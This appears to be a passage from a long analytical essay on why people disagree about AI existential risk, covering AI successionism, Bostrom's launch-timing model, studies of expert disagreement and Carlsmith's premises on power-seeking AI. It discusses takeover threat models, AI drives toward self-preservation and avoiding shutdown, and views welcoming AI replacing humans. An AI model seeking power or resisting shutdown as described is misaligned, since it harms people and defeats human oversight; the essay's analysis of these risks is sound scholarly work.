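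Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that the two men don't really care whether the human species dies out and don't oppose superintelligence as such. It is right about superintelligence, as they say themselves, but the claim that they don't care about extinction conflicts with their description of wiping out humanity as "a grotesque tragedy in its own right".

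Kurzweil and Goertzel want much the same future, with long lives and minds that surpass those of today's humans. Researchers who studied disputes about AI risk found that values were a minor source of disagreement. Even so, people who agree on every prediction can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about who has to survive for an outcome to count as good, or about how much harm a delay does.

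### Machines as successors

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would outgrow us and carry on civilisation without us. Someone who sees machines this way can expect biological humans to disappear and still call the outcome good.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that some such succession is inevitable. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he gave four steps:

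1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, will take over from humanity as it is now. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted all four steps, and a pessimist could too. The first step is close to Good's fear, late in life, that international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

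Sutton's reasons for welcoming the change are separate from his forecast. He ranks it with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe, because intelligent beings will for the first time come from design instead of reproduction. He says people can choose to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or strangers to fear. He also thinks the world is now "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

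Patel objected that kinship is not enough, since Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. But Yudkowsky and Soares quote him imagining a case in which everything fails and AIs take over and kill everyone, then asking, "is it so bad?" That remark is hard to reconcile with his view that change should be voluntary, because the people killed would not have agreed to the takeover.

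Elon Musk says that an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, over whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humans, led him to help found OpenAI. In his lawsuit against the company, Musk testified that Page predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk also testified that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans, so long as the AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

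Other accounts of Page's view are milder. In Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, cited in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In a New York Times account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page expected that humans would merge with machines and that the best of many competing intelligences would win. Of these sources, only Musk describes Page as accepting human extinction, and he did so in court to explain why he had founded the organisation he was suing.

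IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk used to offer the bootloader comparison as a warning, but now says humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He still warns about AI's dangers.

### When the successor feels nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares care about minds unlike their own too, but they doubt that a superintelligence built in a hurry would be a worthy successor. It might not be conscious. Even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds, and it might prevent any from arising.

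Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an engineer who values complexity takes comfort in the thought that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy drives left over from its training. No two puppets speak the same lines, so the shows are complex, but nobody is there to watch them. The AI never had feelings and has long since had itself taken apart.

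The parable is a good answer to anyone who values intelligence or complexity for its own sake, regardless of whether anyone experiences it. It has less force against Sutton if the successors turn out to be conscious and happy, which is a factual question nobody can yet settle. Even then, humans would have been killed, and some people who welcome succession object to that too. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* predicts that something smarter will replace humanity and describes the successors as "my grandchildren", but agrees that people like its author should not suddenly go extinct.

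To see how much these differences matter, suppose three people agree on the chances of three futures but have different standards for what counts as a good one.

| Future | Chance | Values any advanced intelligence | Values any conscious, happy minds | Also requires people alive now to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and conscious AIs live together | 50% | Good | Good | Good |
| Conscious, happy AIs kill humans and replace them | 30% | Good | Good | Catastrophe |
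| Unfeeling AIs kill humans and fill space with machinery | 20% | Good | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| **Total chance of catastrophe** | | **0%** | **20%** | **50%** |

Someone who values any advanced intelligence sees no risk, while someone who requires present people to survive has good reason to be a pessimist. Page, as Musk describes him, holds the first view. Calling someone an optimist because they expect a good result for "humans or their descendants" is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether an AI counts as a descendant.

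### Goertzel's grandmother and Bostrom's galaxies

People who agree about who should survive can still disagree about how long to wait before building AGI. When commenters accused Goertzel of risking everyone's lives, he replied in his 2010 essay for IEET that people who avoid building beneficial AGI because of speculative fears are "killing my grandma". But he wanted researchers to build early AGI systems and study their ethics before deciding what to do next, which might include a pause.

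*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates a much larger loss from delay. It assumes that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ biological humans, so every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If a civilisation could last a billion years, 1% of its future is ten million years, and Bostrom accordingly wrote that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

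That argument includes people who might never exist. On a person-affecting view, which gives weight only to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, Bostrom thought speed mattered much more, because people alive today would have to survive long enough to benefit.

He returned to this view twenty-three years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once, as opposed to never, then increases life expectancy if:

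(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

The chance of death can therefore be as high as 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33.3%.

Soares puts the chance of doom "above 95 percent" and Yudkowsky puts it at 99.5%, according to *The AI doomers are not making an argument*. At exactly 95%, people would still gain on average, with 70 expected years against 40, but at 99.5% they would have only seven. These averages don't reflect the risk most people would be taking. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and some of his later models allow for this caution.

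### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying. These are some of the delays that give people alive now the longest lives on average:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
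| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Fast progress makes long delays unnecessary, and very slow progress makes them pointless unless the risk is extreme. It follows from Bostrom's formula that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to:

risk at launch = (d − s) ÷ (d + r)

Here d is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, s is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets d at 2.5% and s at about 0.07%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 10.5%, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%.

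Many of the assumptions in Bostrom's model can change the best launch date. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, but if people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Goertzel proposed something similar in 2010.

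Readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that many want humanity to continue after them. They also argued that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress would justify a longer wait. He replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics. Häggström, who fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65, was unpersuaded. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent.

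### The price of a ten-year delay

A simpler calculation shows what a delay costs people alive now. It rests on these assumptions:

- There are 8.3 billion people alive, and 170,000 of them die each day, which is Bostrom's figure for daily deaths.
- A safe superintelligence launched today would prevent all of these deaths from the start.
- An unsafe one would kill everyone immediately.
- Ten more years of work would make it completely safe, and no other catastrophe would happen in the meantime.
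- Every death counts equally.

Waiting ten years would cause about 620 million deaths, or 7.5% of everyone alive. Launching today with a 7.5% chance of catastrophe would cause the same expected number of deaths. If the risk is lower, waiting would cause more expected deaths than it prevents.

The break-even risk would fall to about 3.9% if superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, and would rise to about 12% if ten years of work left a 5% risk.

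Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die in the near term. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but means that 22% of people die in the first decade, about three times as many as his own figure for daily deaths implies. Most people die late in life, and the present death rate is about 0.75% a year. If the formula uses that rate and risk falls by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk reaches 6% instead of 19%. For a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to about eleven years. The case for haste is therefore weaker than in Bostrom's model, even for someone who cares only about people alive now.

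Counting future generations changes the answer much more. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, a ten-year delay uses up only one hundred-millionth of its future. But waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence might remove. The 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these dangers against the risk from AI and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. The next table gives the break-even risk for a ten-year delay, assuming that a safe superintelligence would end all other risks of extinction.

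| Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Counting only people alive now | Counting all future generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.000001% |
| 0.1% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 16% | 9.6% |

Suppose two people both think that launching superintelligence today would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, that launching it in ten years would have none, and that other extinction risks are 0.1% a year. Even though they agree on the facts, the one who counts only people alive now would launch it today, while the one who counts future generations would wait.

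The dispute matters much less at the odds Soares gives. With a 95% risk today and no other dangers, waiting ten years would save lives among people alive now even if it lowered the risk only to 94.5%, because a launch today would almost certainly kill the people who would die during the wait. He and Yudkowsky can therefore defend a ten-year halt without counting future generations, as long as the halt makes superintelligence a little safer. Bostrom lists several ways a halt might fail to make it safer. Developers might move their work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or hardware might keep improving during the halt, so that AI advances explosively when it ends.

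## What surveys, transcripts and structured debates show

Comparing Goertzel's argument with Yudkowsky's shows which premises they dispute, but not how common each dispute is. Three studies have tried to measure disagreement about AI risk across larger groups. One used language models to analyze podcast interviews, one had forecasters and AI experts argue for eight weeks, and one surveyed machine-learning researchers. All three compare people who worry about AI with people who don't, and these groups don't exactly match the pessimists and optimists.

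### Podcast interviews

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The interviews usually last two or three hours, so guests have time to explain their reasons. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. The models also supplied unstated premises that a guest's argument needed.

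They sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, value judgments, and definitions.

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Matching each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different person gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these, the two conclusions were incompatible, and in 7,477 the models also found at least one specific point where the arguments conflicted.

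A conflict is a "root" if it does not depend on any other conflict. To test this, the models imagined the two speakers settling one dispute and asked whether another would then disappear. For example, they found seven conflicts between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, but only three roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace
- whether well-behaved AIs could contain rogue ones
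- whether people's past success in finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

The other four conflicts, including one over whether developers can reliably build in obedience, all depended on the first root.

Counting roots alone could mislead, because people who state many facts give their opponents many to dispute. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the roots with its share of all the premises in the two arguments. If four of the two arguments' ten premises are factual, this base rate predicts that 40% of the roots will be factual.

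| Type of premise | Share of roots | Base rate | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

Forecasts caused more than twice as many root disagreements as expected from the base rate, and facts caused only about half as many as expected. Guests on both sides mostly agreed about the present and disagreed about what it would lead to.

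People often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts might miss conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recovered many unstated values, which made up 42.5% of the evaluative premises. The method also found many more value disputes when guests disagreed about AI and human relationships, where evaluations made up 29.6% of the roots. In that debate, people can accept that a chatbot makes its users feel less lonely and still deny that it is a real friend. This is a good reply, but a model that fills in a missing value probably supplies a conventional one, such as that human extinction is bad, so it could miss a guest who would be content for machines to replace humans.

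The study is also smaller than the number of pairs suggests, because all 7,477 come from the same 193 conclusions, although the intervals in the table allow for this. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the models later classified the disagreements. Both working models matched the final decision about whether a conflict was a root 72.5% of the time. Causal claims and forecasts can also be hard to tell apart. LeCun's claim that good AIs could contain rogue ones, for example, is both causal and about the future. The combined share of the two types, about two-thirds of the roots, is therefore more reliable than either share alone.

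### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another, but neither group changed the other's views much. The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

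The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in December 2025. They recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters.

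For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a permanent collapse, such as one that kept the population below a million for at least a million years.

| Question | Median of the worried group | Median of the sceptics |
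|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The arguments had little effect. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

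Both groups also expected powerful AI, which the study defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 405 years earlier than the sceptics'. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

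Much of the disagreement was about when harm would come. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, over a thousand years, to a set of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human wellbeing. They spread that risk fairly evenly over the millennium, while the worried group placed most of its risk before 2100. Several sceptics thought their own estimates of extinction risk were alarmingly high.

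Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%.

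Such a small effect is unsurprising, even after eight weeks' work, because the two sides would already disagree less if one forthcoming answer could settle most of the dispute. To illustrate a fairly informative question, the study describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4% if the sign appears and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't. Even after the warning, the sceptic would be much less worried than the median member of the other group.

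The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics were most interested in lethal technologies and in demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. A breakthrough in alignment might reassure the worried participants without changing the sceptics' views. Members of both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

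Different assumptions underlay these disputes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the worried participants had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history will stop being a guide. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

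The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general. The forecasts also date from spring 2023, and superforecasters have since proved to be among those who most underestimated AI progress. This weakens the sceptics' case for slow change more than it weakens their views on what goals AI will have or how hard humanity is to kill.

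### A survey of machine-learning researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked researchers how familiar they were with AI safety ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The statements came from objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied.

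The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These are correlations, and plenty of people held some beliefs from each cluster. For example, 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were overstated.

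Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The study asked respondents how well they knew instrumental convergence, the reason an indifferent AI could be dangerous. Its abstract reports that only 21% had heard of the idea, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and about 16% knew a little about it.

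People who knew AI safety concepts did tend to worry more about AI. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

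Field directly tested the effect of reading by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. None clearly changed people's views. That is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just need better information, though a reading of under five minutes is a weak test.

The sample also contained very few safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. All the average scores for this group are exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven researchers rated the statements. Their answers differed so much from the other participants' that the difference is probably real, but seven people are too few to represent safety researchers in general.

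### Sceptics counted as optimists

The most important limit of all three studies for comparing the two camps is that many of the unworried people in them seem to be sceptical of forecasts rather than optimistic.

Field's survey provides the clearest evidence. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to superintelligence. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that such AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the second claim was 3.57 among safety researchers and 2.40 among academics. The safety researchers, who worried most, were therefore more likely to think AGI was within reach. The survey doesn't show how much of their extra worry came from that forecast and how much from their beliefs about how AGI would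 behave.

The "controllable tool" cluster may contain optimists as well, because people who held its beliefs tended to want AGI sooner. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away could give the same answer about turning an AI off as someone who wants AGI next year.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study are harder to classify. Their median date for AI to displace humans was 2450. Someone who rejects the singularity could give a late date or answer "never", but so could an optimist who expects people to keep control of superintelligence or merge with it. The institute lists the sceptics' timelines for superintelligence as a question for further research. It also found that the two groups disagreed about how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, so forecast scepticism explains at least part of the gap.

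The podcast sample is mixed. When Koçak and colleagues grouped the optimistic arguments by mechanism, the most common was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which ten guests argued. By a rough count, 16 of the 101 optimistic entries in their catalogue are reasons to doubt that superintelligence is near or that AI could rapidly improve itself. Another 19 are reasons to expect good results from very advanced AI, for example that it would solve other threats to humanity or would be too wise to pursue one goal at any cost. Most of the rest, such as the claim that the real danger is human misuse, could come from someone with either view.

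People don't always argue from the belief that puts them in a group. LeCun is a forecast sceptic, but the argument of his that the models compared with Yampolskiy's relies on gradual progress, built-in safeguards and good AIs that defend people against bad ones, and Altman could make most of the same argument.

Grouping forecast sceptics with real optimists probably overstates how much forecasts divide optimists from pessimists, because forecast sceptics are defined by disputing the forecast. The published average, in which 25.7% of root disagreements were about forecasts, could also hide a large difference between the two groups. Nobody has calculated the true split, but if half the optimistic arguments came from sceptics and 40% of the sceptics' root disagreements with pessimists were about forecasts, the figure for real optimists would be only 11.4%.

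Values may divide the camps more than the podcast study suggests. People who expect superintelligence within ten years have more reason to decide whether machines would be acceptable successors to humanity than people who think it is centuries away. Four guests in the catalogue argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died out. Pessimists could accept that forecast and still consider the result a catastrophe.

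### What a better sample would look like

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a March 2026 Harvard talk on the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from about 50% before the talk to 70% afterwards. The question did not cover when superintelligence would arrive, so this survey can't separate optimists from forecast sceptics either.

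The survey bears on Field's idea about unfamiliarity. Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject were about as worried as those who knew a lot. Afterwards, 60% of those who had heard only a little raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. This suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade, rather than less worried to begin with. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so it may differ from Field's researchers in many ways.

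A survey designed to compare the two camps would need to ask about the forecast separately from the outcome. It could proceed like this:

1. Define superintelligence, and ask for the chance that it arrives within fifteen years.
2. Ask everyone to suppose that it does arrive by then, and to give the chance of catastrophe in that case.
3. Ask who has to survive for the outcome to count as good, so that people who welcome machine successors don't appear to be making a different prediction.
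4. Ask for the chance that each disputed premise is true, again supposing that superintelligence arrives.

The main sample would be people who gave the arrival of superintelligence at least a 50% chance. Their answers to the second question would divide them into optimists, pessimists and people in between. Forecast sceptics would answer the same questions as a separate group, to show whether they are unworried only because they think superintelligence is far away.

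Such a survey would have to be much larger than Field's. If 40% of one camp and 60% of the other accepted a premise, the survey would need about 100 people from each camp to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each camp made up a fifth of respondents, that would take 500 replies, or about 5,000 emails at Field's response rate.

An easier first step would be to reanalyse the podcast interviews, since Koçak and colleagues have released their data and prompts. The guests include Altman and Hassabis as well as Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. Researchers could keep only the guests who said they expected superintelligence within, say, twenty years, and recalculate the shares. The remaining sample might be small, and many guests may never have given a date.

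The Forecasting Research Institute could also repeat its eight-week debate with two groups that both expect superintelligence soon. Since they would already agree on that, they could spend the time looking for evidence about a superintelligence's goals, such as whether an AI still behaves well when it has no reason to think anyone is testing it.

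## Calculating how much each premise changes the conclusion

A survey like that would show how far apart the camps are on each premise, but not how much each premise matters to the conclusion. To find that out, we can treat the argument as a chain of probabilities. For people who expect superintelligence soon, the four main disputed premises make this chain:

chance of catastrophe = chance the AI has bad goals × chance the error is fatal × chance nobody corrects it in time × chance merger doesn't help

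Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The second, for example, is the probability that an error in the AI's goals is fatal, given that there is an error.

### Swapping one premise at a time

The percentages in the first two columns are made up for illustration. The next two columns show how each person's total would change if they adopted the other's figure for that premise alone.

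| Premise | Pessimist | Optimist | Pessimist's total after the swap | Optimist's total after the swap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has bad goals | 90% | 30% | 21% | 4% | 29% |
| The error is fatal | 90% | 30% | 21% | 4% | 29% |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3.6% | 26% |
| Merger doesn't help | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2.6% | 17% |
| **Total before any swap** | **62%** | **1.4%** | | | |

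The last column uses a logarithmic scale because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together. The pessimist's total is about 46 times the optimist's, and the premise about goals accounts for a factor of 3 (90% ÷ 30%), so its share is log 3 ÷ log 46, or about 29%. If the column used percentage points, each premise's share would depend on the order in which the optimist adopted the pessimist's figures. Changing the figure for goals first raises the total by less than 3 points, but changing it last raises it by 41.

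With these numbers, any one premise can look decisive to the pessimist, since giving it up brings the risk well below half. None looks decisive to the optimist, who would put the risk at no more than 32% even after conceding three of the four. Whether a premise passes the test for being disputed can therefore depend on whose list we start from.

A different optimist could reach the same total of 1.4% by disagreeing with the pessimist only about goals and estimating a 2% chance that AI has bad ones. Strong evidence that AI has bad goals would then raise this optimist's total to about 62%, compared with 4% for the first optimist.

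### Carlsmith's six premises

While he was at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a calculation of this kind with his own estimates. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they have an accurate picture of what they could gain from power over people. He gave these probabilities for events by 2070, each supposing that the earlier ones happen:

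1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
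6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%, an estimate he called unstable. The result fell to about 1% when he used low figures for every premise and rose to about 40% when he used high ones. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without listing new figures for the separate premises.

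Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of the report to give their own numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, was among the most worried. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought that people could correct most failures, and that the AIs they failed to correct would probably have values that were only subtly wrong, or even better than humans' values. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) thought 5% was much too low, while Thorstad thought it was far too high. A group of superforecasters finished a separate review in May 2023.

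| Premise | Soares | Kokotajlo | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Superforecasters (median) | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 85% | 77% | 65% | 25% | 80% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 100% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 90% | 75% | 40% | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 95% | 90% | 65% | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 95% | 95% | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
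| 6. Existential catastrophe | 100% | 98% | 95% | 50% | 40% | 98% |
| **Product of all six** | **69%** | **44%** | **5%** | **0.5%** | **0.2%** | **0.00002%** |
| **Product without the first** | **81%** | **57%** | **8%** | **2%** | **0.3%** | **0.00003%** |

The bottom row is the fairer comparison between optimists and pessimists, since both expect such systems to arrive. Aschenbrenner's total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, but much of the difference comes from his lower figure for the first premise. Without that premise, his total is about a quarter of Carlsmith's.

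The third and fifth premises come close to being decisive between Soares and Thorstad, accounting for 45% and 35% of the gap between their totals on a logarithmic scale. Adopting Thorstad's figure for the third premise alone would lower Soares's total from 69% to 0.08%, while the reverse change would raise Thorstad's total only to 0.02%.

Thorstad's objection seems to have changed little. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that AI will disempower humanity. But he also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, so we can't treat the gap between him and Soares as the gap between the two camps.

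Aschenbrenner is a better stand-in for an optimist once we set aside his doubts about timing. The fifth premise accounts for about 43% of the gap between him and Soares, the third for 22%, and the sixth for 19%. This pattern looks more like the made-up example, where several moderate disagreements combine into a large one.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. They expected people to build dangerous systems but also to contain them. Carlsmith wrote that their numbers had made him only somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise, which he saw as largely a question of ethics.

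### When one premise makes the next more likely

One objection to these calculations is that the premises depend on one another. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the rule does not require independence. But people must estimate each probability assuming the earlier premises are true, which they find hard.

For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to make safe. If it is hard, each of four premises independently has a 90% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Someone who considers the premises separately will give each 60% and multiply to get a 13% chance that all four are true. The correct figure is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, which is 33%. The first premise should get 60%, but each true premise is evidence that AI is hard to make safe, so the next three should get 75%,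 84% and 88%, each assuming the earlier ones are true.

Swapping one premise at a time has the same weakness, because it leaves the other figures unchanged. An optimist who became convinced that AI will have bad goals would probably also lose some confidence in the engineers who are supposed to correct those goals.

Soares argued that the later probabilities should become very high, because if the future has already matched the first two steps of somebody's argument, that person was probably right about something important. Carlsmith agreed in principle but could find few common causes that would make several premises true together. He saw no obvious link between how easy alignment is and either how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. His best candidate was that Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general.

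### Long chains and small totals

Another objection is that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, even if nobody has learned anything new, because people are reluctant to give any premise a probability as high as 99%. If they give every premise 50%, three premises produce 12.5% and six produce 1.6%. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these and suspected that the method had produced the number.

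Soares found a milder version of the effect in his own estimates. He got 77% from a three-premise version of the argument and 69% from the six-premise version, and he thought even the higher figure was probably too low. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Part of the superforecasters' gap is statistical, since a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

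This pattern is called the multi-stage fallacy. Soares gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, which made success look very unlikely. Trump won the nomination. Carlsmith replied that a good argument should make any common cause, such as whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, a separate premise.

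Carlsmith also pointed out that some predictions do require several things to happen. A forecast that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should account for each step. A short argument can hide such steps. His own three-premise version also gave about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Comparing a long version with a short one is a useful check, but it works best if different people estimate each.

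### Routes that a chain leaves out

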